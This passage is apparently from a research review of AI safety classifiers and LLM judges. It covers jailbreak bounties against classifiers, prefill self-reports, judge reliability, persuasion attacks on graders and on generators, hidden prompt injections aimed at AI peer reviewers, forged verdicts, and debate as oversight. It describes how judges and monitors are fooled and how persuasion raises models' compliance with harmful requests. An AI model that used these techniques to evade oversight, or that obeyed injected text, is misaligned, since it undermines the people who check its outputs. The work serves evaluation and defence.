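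Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the attackers' prompts through several versions of the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The developers had built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model being protected, so a version of that model was much harder to manipulate as a judge than as a generator. The prototype's many false alarms explain some of this difference, but probably not most of it. An improved version did even better on the same prompts while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, although the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

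Specialised training also accounts for part of the advantage. Sharma and colleagues tried three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the judge. Their trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks than any of these, added fewer refusals and used less compute.

### Why a judge needs to see the request

*LLM Self Defense* hid the request from the judge so that deception in the request could not mislead it. But some replies look harmless unless the judge knows what the user asked. Attackers exploited this weakness in the first Anthropic system, whose reply classifier saw only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested classifiers that read each reply together with its request. The table counts serious breaches, in which an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

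| System | Serious breaches found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

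The counts are so small that chance alone could easily explain the difference between the first two systems. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first system, which is better evidence that context helps. The questions and payments also changed between some rounds, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

A low rate also doesn't mean that a system is unbreakable. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort. When Cunningham and colleagues published their results, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

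The final system uses little compute because its first stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal state as Claude writes, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the separate classifier. On roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the generator's internal state contained usable evidence of harm even while the generator was complying. The probe's and that classifier's scores were also less correlated than the scores of two classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks.

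False refusals and new jailbreaks remained a problem for later models. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 to stop a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is only limited evidence of how well it would block undiscovered techniques. A month later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic kept its restrictions on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology.

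### Asking a model whether it meant its reply

A model that judges its own reply in the same conversation still has the earlier text in its context. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested whether such a model can tell that someone else wrote the start of its reply. The study used ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,085 harmful prompts. Each model either replied freely or continued from opening words that the researchers supplied. The researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

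On prompts where the supplied opening changed whether a safety classifier rated the reply safe, the models said they had meant 25.3% of the forced replies. They did not necessarily recognise the other three quarters as forced, because the per-model results imply that they also claimed only about 48% of their free replies. Qwen3 4B claimed 6% of forced replies and 14% of free ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. Qwen3 14B distinguished them much better, claiming 13% of forced replies and 87% of free ones.

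Even a large gap has two possible explanations. The model might recognise that the reply was not its own, or it might only recognise that the content was harmful and disown it for that reason. Nguyen and colleagues separated these with a placebo, a forced opening of the same length that was harmless and had nothing to do with the request. A model that detects forced text should disown the placebo, while one that reacts only to harm should claim it as often as a free reply. These are the shares of replies that five models claimed, across all prompts:

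| Model | Free reply | Harmful opening forced | Harmless opening forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The Qwen models reacted only to harm. They claimed irrelevant text they had not chosen to write as readily as they claimed their own replies. The Gemma models disowned the placebo most often, so they were responding to something other than harm. This does not mean they knew how the reply came about, because a reply that starts on an unrelated subject looks like an accident to any reader.

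The models' ability to disown forced replies also seems to depend on the mechanism that makes them refuse. When Nguyen and colleagues suppressed an internal signal linked to refusal in six models, the gap between free and forced replies almost disappeared. Suppressing random signals also reduced the gap in several models, so the effect is not specific to that signal. If a judge relies on the same mechanism as the generator, an attack that weakens refusal could also weaken the judge, and the two could fail together.

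Models trained to answer the question correctly became better at it, but most of them then produced harmful replies more often after forced openings, by up to 28.6 percentage points. The improvement also did not carry over to a differently worded question about whether anyone had tampered with the reply. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening outputs with an independent safeguard.

Asking about harm rather than intention seems to work better, at least with a much stronger model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has Claude assess the safety of a conversation right after each of its replies. Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the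 conversation. However, these figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both miss. A false-positive rate of 1% is also easier to tolerate when the flags help staff choose what to review than when they block replies.

### When judges meet unfamiliar replies

Researchers usually validate safety judges on ordinary harmful and harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether four published judges, including Llama Guard 3, stay accurate under the conditions of a real attack study. It covered attacks that can distort a reply, models that write in different styles, and kinds of harm that vary in how hard they are to recognise. People labelled 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack.

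On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. When the harmful requests were undisguised, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of those from a much larger Gemma model. Another judge's AUROC on the Llama replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. With AUROCs this low, adjusting the threshold for calling a reply harmful could not fix the judge's poor accuracy.

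These results do not mean that judges are close to chance on all traffic. To save effort, human labellers saw only replies that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, and kept the harmless replies that the fifth judge had misclassified. That made the sample much harder than the one in *LLM Self Defense*, where the harmful replies were explicit. The labellers also counted partial help with caveats as harmful, so some apparent errors may reflect a different definition of harm.

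Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to misjudge the same replies. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. For some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong.

Such errors also distort what researchers believe about generators, because a judge usually decides whether an attack has succeeded. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless replies to the same request. A researcher who counts any flagged reply as a successful attack would then record the generator as vulnerable, even though it resisted every time. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a very low false-positive rate can matter.

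*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. If the measured rate is 90% and the precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 27%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction is approximate because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. It can also lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged replies, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to have worked. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

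Similar errors may affect the evidence for the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues used a model to grade how much harmful detail each reply contained, and found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. The grader's mistakes made the protected system look weaker than it was. A grader that overlooked harmful replies would make the system look stronger than it was, and checking only the replies it flagged would not reveal the mistake.

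## Persuasive wording in work submitted for grading

Authors who know a model will grade their work can try to get a better mark without improving it, for example by claiming that an expert has checked it. Such claims can raise the marks models give to wrong mathematical solutions, but usually by no more than about a tenth of a point out of five. The mark depended far more on how lenient the judge was to begin with. Persuasion has larger effects on judges that hear only one side of a dispute and on generators asked for something they would normally refuse, but researchers measured those effects in ways that don't allow a direct comparison.

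### Adding persuasion to wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took questions from six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a solution with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, in the style of a student who believed the solution was right. Fourteen models then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive wording.

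The additions used seven techniques: consistency with the judge's past marks, majority opinion, flattery, reciprocity (the author has worked hard and hopes for fairness in return), pity, expert authority, and the judge's identity as a logical model. A typical appeal to the majority was "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution." An appeal to authority was a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the answer. Such a claim would be some evidence if true, but the judge couldn't verify it and could check the mathematics directly.

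Hwang and colleagues report the most detail for four of the judges, with 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of these combinations, consistency in 22, majority opinion in 11 and pity in 7. Where scores rose, the average increase ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for consistency. The largest single increase was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19.

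Those averages leave out the cases in which persuasion failed or backfired. The scores GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and across all 42 they fell by an average of 0.7%. Appeals to the majority lowered its scores on every benchmark. Scores from some of the other ten judges changed much more. A claim of expert approval raised the scores given by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, by 53% on a benchmark with only 40 questions, but by 3% to 5% on the other five.

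Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. In the Qwen 2.5 family, an appeal to consistency raised grades by an average of 0.13 points for the smallest model, 0.31 and 0.27 for the next two, 0.08 for the 14B model and 0.13 for the 72B model.

Three further tests used only Qwen 2.5 14B. In the first, combining appeals to consistency and identity added 0.27 points on average, over three times as much as an appeal to consistency alone. In the second, the judge compared two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders. Adding an appeal to consistency to the first set of solutions raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The second set's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all of the net gain came from pairs that the judge had previously called ties.

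The third test added a warning to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. This weakened some techniques, including consistency, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive claims often appeared in its reasons. These results are weak evidence about warnings in general, since they come from a single benchmark on which persuasion had changed the judge's average by less than 0.07 points even without a warning. In the experiments on hidden instructions, a well-chosen warning had stopped some attacks completely.

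### Lenient marks before any persuasion

Without any persuasion, all 14 judges gave the wrong solutions fairly high marks, with averages from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5. The table shows the averages for seven of the judges, with each benchmark weighted equally.

| Judge | Average score without persuasion | Change with an appeal to consistency | Change with a claim of expert approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.9 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
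| GPT-4o | 3.0 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.4 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | +0.27 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.5 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.1 | +0.20 | +0.19 |

Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o as the judge would lower the average mark for these wrong solutions by 1.1 points. Removing the appeal to consistency from them would lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks by only 0.2. A developer worried about wrong work passing should therefore check a judge's ordinary marking before testing its resistance to persuasive wording.

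However, a mark of 3.5 for a wrong solution isn't necessarily a mistake. The judges had to give one score that covered clarity, completeness and precision as well as correctness, and many teachers would give most of the marks to a clear solution with one arithmetic error. Thirteen of the 14 judges gave their lowest average score to solutions from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. This fits partial credit, because a short solution contains little correct work apart from the error. Hwang and colleagues also included no correct solutions, so their results don't show how differently these judges would have scored right and wrong work.

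Comparisons with human graders suggest that partial credit explains only some of the leniency. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four newer models graded 224 answers from real high-school exams, using a marking scheme for each problem. On a sample of 50 answers, two human experts gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The models matched the expert mark at most 38% of the time and missed it by at least two points on 26% to 49% of answers. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements, 26 involved calculation errors, for which it often gave credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

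The same judges were more accurate on solutions that language models had written in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by two points or more on 13% of these, compared with 29% of the real students' answers. Tests that use only model-written errors, like those of Hwang and colleagues, may therefore overstate how accurate judges would be in a classroom.

Models are similarly lenient when grading university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. A pass required a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, so giving flawed proofs some credit would not be enough to explain the gap.

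Giving the judge a correct solution to compare against helps considerably. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge without a reference solution or marking scheme gave the weakest proofs an average of 1.7 points too many. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that supplying the solution removed 85% of cases in which models gave too much credit. But the models also gave too little credit more often, and when the supplied solution was wrong, all five rejected a correct answer because it didn't match.

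### When a judge should be open to persuasion

A mathematical solution is right or wrong whatever its author says about it, so the added sentences should not have affected the grade. In other kinds of judging, arguments are part of what the judge has to assess. A court, for example, should consider a lawyer's best point but should not always side with the more eloquent lawyer.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested language models as judges on 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one appeal judge had dissented in each case, so there was no agreed answer. Four language models of varying skill wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. In each test, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, then decided the case.

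Each advocate appeared on a random side, so any two should win equally often if the quality of argument doesn't affect the judge. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins over n trials. This equals the stronger advocate's win rate minus 50%, so 75 wins in 100 trials gives 0.25. Across 20 judge set-ups, the averages over all pairs of advocates imply that the stronger one won about 58% to 70% of the time. The best advocate beat the worst from 63% to over 90% of the time.

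A low score on this measure may mean that the judge reached its verdict independently of the arguments, or that it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these possibilities. In the first, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which should not affect a sound verdict. In the second, they had judges decide without any arguments, then showed them only a strong argument for the opposite result, either in a new prompt or as a reply to the verdict.

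| Judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by an opposing argument in a new prompt | Verdicts changed by the same kind of argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 22% | 44% | 75% |
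| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 65% | 20% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Swapping the order changed GPT-5 nano's verdict in 58% of trials, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choices, and the model also gave way to most one-sided arguments. The first column, where it looks as independent as Claude Sonnet 4.5, is therefore misleading. Gemini's verdicts were much more stable, which suggests that it was mostly following its own assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way five times as often when the argument came as a reply to its verdict, which resembles the effect of conversational rebuttals, but GPT-5.1 gave way less often in that case.

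These tests show whether a judge is stable, but not whether it responds to the right features of an argument. To test that, Suttle and Lillis had two advocates argue against each other and gave only one a summary of the arguments from the real case. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate model and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The same model wrote for both sides, so this is some evidence that the judges responded to legal substance. The effect was small, though, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.

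Other results suggest that judges also respond to less relevant features. Gemini 3 Pro favored the advocate who made fewer separate points, while all four Qwen set-ups favored the one who made more. Two law graduates rated arguments for the same side and, like the judge models, preferred GPT-5.1's. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the models consistently rated it least persuasive. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for which arguments should have won.

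When questions have known answers, researchers can distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation by counting corrections and mistaken switches separately, as Kim and Khashabi did. When there are no known answers, they can change only the content or only the wording. Hwang and colleagues added claims about the mathematics without changing the mathematics itself, while the test with the real legal arguments changed what the advocate knew. The main legal experiment changed content and wording at once, so its win rates don't measure how easy the judges are to manipulate.

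### Letting someone answer the persuasive argument

A one-sided argument changed most of the weaker judges' verdicts, which is a reason to let an opponent answer it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate, an idea proposed by Irving and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, either a person or a model, had not seen the story. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

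| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. In debates, where an opponent could reply, this helped the side with the right answer more, so judges became more accurate. With a single adviser and no one to reply, it helped the wrong answer more, and judges became less accurate.

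Two features of these debates helped the judge find the correct answer. The judge didn't have the story, so the debaters supplied information as well as arguments, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in the text. A dishonest debater could quote selectively but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as verified. A judge that grades an essay or a proof usually has the whole text already and has no such tool for checking claims about it.

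More recent experiments without hidden texts have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used questions about unfamiliar science and technology, and chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

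Carro and colleagues' model judges benefited much less:

| Model judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to help and could mainly lead them away from correct answers. The result for Gemma is more worrying, because debate is supposed to help weak judges, and Gemma ended up no better than chance.

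Carro and colleagues also told judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, to imitate people with prior opinions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but it barely helped the other three large models. A judge that kept its assigned false belief may have been just following its instructions, so these figures are weaker evidence about stubbornness than the human results.

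*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. The study used programming and logic problems, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model defended its own answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, judges were more accurate when they heard both the defence and the critic than when they heard only the defence. Hearing the critic had no clear effect in the other two pairings.

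In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it is easy to test beforehand whether a critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before.

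Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Extra rounds may matter more for a very weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. During training, this judge stayed more accurate when the first speaker could answer the critic, which had not helped a normal judge. The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

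Two studies support Irving and colleagues' assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Khan and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The second result supports the assumption only if the debater's belief is true.

The truth had no such advantage when Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. In panels of three, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of different models did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. A developer who wants several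 judges should therefore use different models and count their votes separately, at least if the alternative is to make copies of one model reach a consensus.

### Persuading generators with the same techniques

Generators respond to many of the same appeals. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven classic principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. They asked it to insult the user or explain how to make restricted substances. The model complied with 33% of plain control requests and 72% of requests that used persuasion.

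A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested whether models that reason before answering are more resistant to persuasion. Meincke and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. In one pair, the person asking was either Marie Curie or a stranger standing near her. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every combination of model and persuasion principle.

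| Principle | Compliance with the control | Compliance with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model first answers an easier request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (the person asking is family) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

The models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to persuade them. The 16-point increase was smaller than the 39-point increase in the first study, but the difference doesn't show how much reasoning helped, because both the requests and the models had changed.

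The compliance figures and the grading results measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether judges are harder to persuade. Expert authority raised compliance by 10 points and the judges' marks by only about 2.5%, even when counting only the cases where it worked. But a compliance rate counts responses that cross a line, while an average score can move without any verdict changing, or move very little while many verdicts change. Suppose a teacher sets a pass mark of 4, and 20 of 100 wrong solutions score 3.9. A persuasive sentence that adds 0.1 to every score raises the average by only 0.1 but lets 20 more wrong solutions pass. If no solution had scored from 3.9 up to 4, the same sentence would have let none through.

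The items also differed in how easily persuasion could change the result. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, whereas Hwang and colleagues did not select solutions close to a pass mark. The strongest technique for generators, commitment, relied on a real earlier exchange in which the model had answered a similar request. The nearest technique for judges, the appeal to consistency, only claimed that the judge had given high marks in the past. The generator results also depend partly on a judge, because a language model decided whether each generator had complied, although its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people.

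A matched comparison would give one model the same wrong solution, with the same claim of expert approval, in both roles. As a judge, the model would grade the solution as correct or incorrect. As a generator, it would answer the question after a user offered the solution as help. Researchers could then measure how many more wrong answers the model accepted in each role because of the claim, with correct solutions as a control. Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Meincke and colleagues ran this test, so their results show that persuasion can affect both roles but not which one it affects more.

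## Text written to change a judge's verdict

An author who expects a model to judge a piece of work can address the judge directly in the text, with an instruction, a forged earlier verdict or a note to whoever is grading. This goes further than persuasive wording, which only tries to make the work look better. The best current models resist the crudest attempts almost completely, but a judge that resists a forgery on one task can be fooled by it on another. Judges that can return only a label or a probability aren't reliably safer than judges that write out a response.

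### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Many researchers now use chatbots to help review papers for conferences and journals. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before publication. Human readers couldn't see the text, but software could extract it from the file. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, confirmed the report and counted 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

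Lin searched for known phrases, so the count of 18 papers is a minimum. Authors could also hide an instruction in the version they submit and leave it out of the public one. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the text as a trap for reviewers who broke rules against using AI. Lin doubts this defense, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author, and all 18 papers asked for favorable treatment.

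ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classified hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that ICML, another large conference, hid its own instructions to catch reviewers who broke its review policies, and rejected the submissions of 398 of them. This method works only because chatbots still follow hidden text. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began giving every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contain no score, so a hidden instruction can't inflate one, though it could still soften the criticism.

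Early evidence on whether the instructions work was mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found in the preprints but could not show that it worked, because the model rated the manuscript very highly without it. Lin found that hidden instructions made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism, but also cites a study in which they raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

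Li, Xiong and colleagues had twelve models review 898 papers from past conferences, with and without one hidden instruction. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of the ratings that had been below 8 out of 10 to 8 or more, which would suggest acceptance. Its effect differed sharply between model families, which may partly be because the more generous models' ratings were closer to 8 to begin with. Without the instruction, Llama 3.3 70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower. The ICLR scale has no 7, so a paper rated 6 needs to rise only one step to reach 8.

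The form of a judge's input also affects how easily it can be manipulated. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared several AI review systems and found the smallest average change in scores in one that gave Claude each paper as images as well as text. Hidden text doesn't show up in the images, so the two versions differ. However, the changes in that system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so some papers' scores changed a lot despite the small average. Another system may have resisted manipulation because a second model, which never received the hidden instruction, reviewed the first model's assessment.

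Checks of this kind can catch hidden text but not ordinary editing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average.

### How much the prompt and the model matter

The choice of a judge's model or its instructions can decide whether an attack works. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built a testing framework called RobustJudge to measure this. A small model wrote deliberately poor answers, and people checked them. Judges then compared each one with a good reference answer, in both orders. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred the poor answer. The table shows how often one fixed attack succeeded on translations under each judge prompt.

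| Judge | Minimal prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt | Prompt optimised by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

The first three are widely used prompts, and none is best for every model. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the attack never succeeded against Llama but almost always succeeded against Mistral. The researchers' own prompt did well on three of the models. It did worse than Arena-Hard on OpenChat, even though the researchers had optimised it on OpenChat against the same attack. With both prompts, the judge writes its own answer first, so that precaution can't explain the differences. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt.

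Training a model to judge didn't reliably help either. In a separate test, ten models scored single answers under seven attacks. The average success rate was 75.5% against models trained as judges and 75.6% against general open models. It was 71% against GPT-4o and 83% against the newer GPT-5. An attack counted as a success if it raised the score by any amount that better content didn't explain. GPT-5's scores rose by only about 1.2 points out of 10 on average, so a poor answer would often still get a poor score.

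Judges were more vulnerable when they had no clear standard of correctness. In the comparison test, three attacks succeeded 62% to 74% of the time on summaries and generated code, and 28% to 31% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Models also differed greatly within a subject, with rates in mathematics of 7% for Qwen and 60% for Mistral. All these figures include cases in which the judge would have preferred the poor answer without an attack. Such mistakes are probably more common for summaries than for mathematics, so the attacks may account for less of the difference between subjects than it seems.

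### The same attacks on three kinds of judge

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only items that a judge handled correctly before the attack. It compares five general models with two kinds of specialised judge. One kind is purpose-built safety classifiers, represented by Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2.

The other was Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe AI. The developer writes the questions in advance and fixes the possible answers, such as yes or no, a list of options, or a scale. The model returns a probability for each answer and never writes text. An injected instruction can't make it return anything outside those answers, but an attacker may only want to change the verdict.

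The researchers gave the judges the same 100 cases per condition, with the same added text, and used the same rules to turn the judges' probabilities into decisions, so differences in the results should come from the judges. They also sent every unaltered case twice more to see how often a judge changed its decision when the text stayed the same. Jev changed its decision in 1.0% of repeats when moderating requests and never when detecting phishing emails. The general models changed theirs in 4.8% to 8.6% of repeats for requests and 1.5% to 5.2% for emails.

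A 5% success rate would therefore be a real effect against Jev but could be noise against a general model. Li, Huang and colleagues compare each result with the judge's repeat rate but don't subtract one from the other. Subtracting would be misleading, because the repeat rate counts every changed decision, including those on harmless items, while the attack success rate counts only flagged items that the judge then lets through.

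| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81–89% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 27% | 15% | 17% | 9–12% |
| Flagged requests passed when they asked only for a general explanation | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
| Phishing emails flagged | 62% | 64% | 61% | 77–81% |
| Flagged phishing emails passed after two combined forgeries | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |

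In moderation, the researchers tried eight forgeries, such as a false record that an earlier check had approved the request. None got any flagged requests past Jev, but some got up to 9% past a general model. The general models were much more easily swayed by a different kind of addition, which limited a harmful request to a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. Both GPT models then passed more than half of the requests they had flagged. These passes may not be failures, because such an explanation may be harmless, and the study didn't check what an assistant would have written in reply. Jev was stricter, but it also flagged over a quarter of harmless requests.

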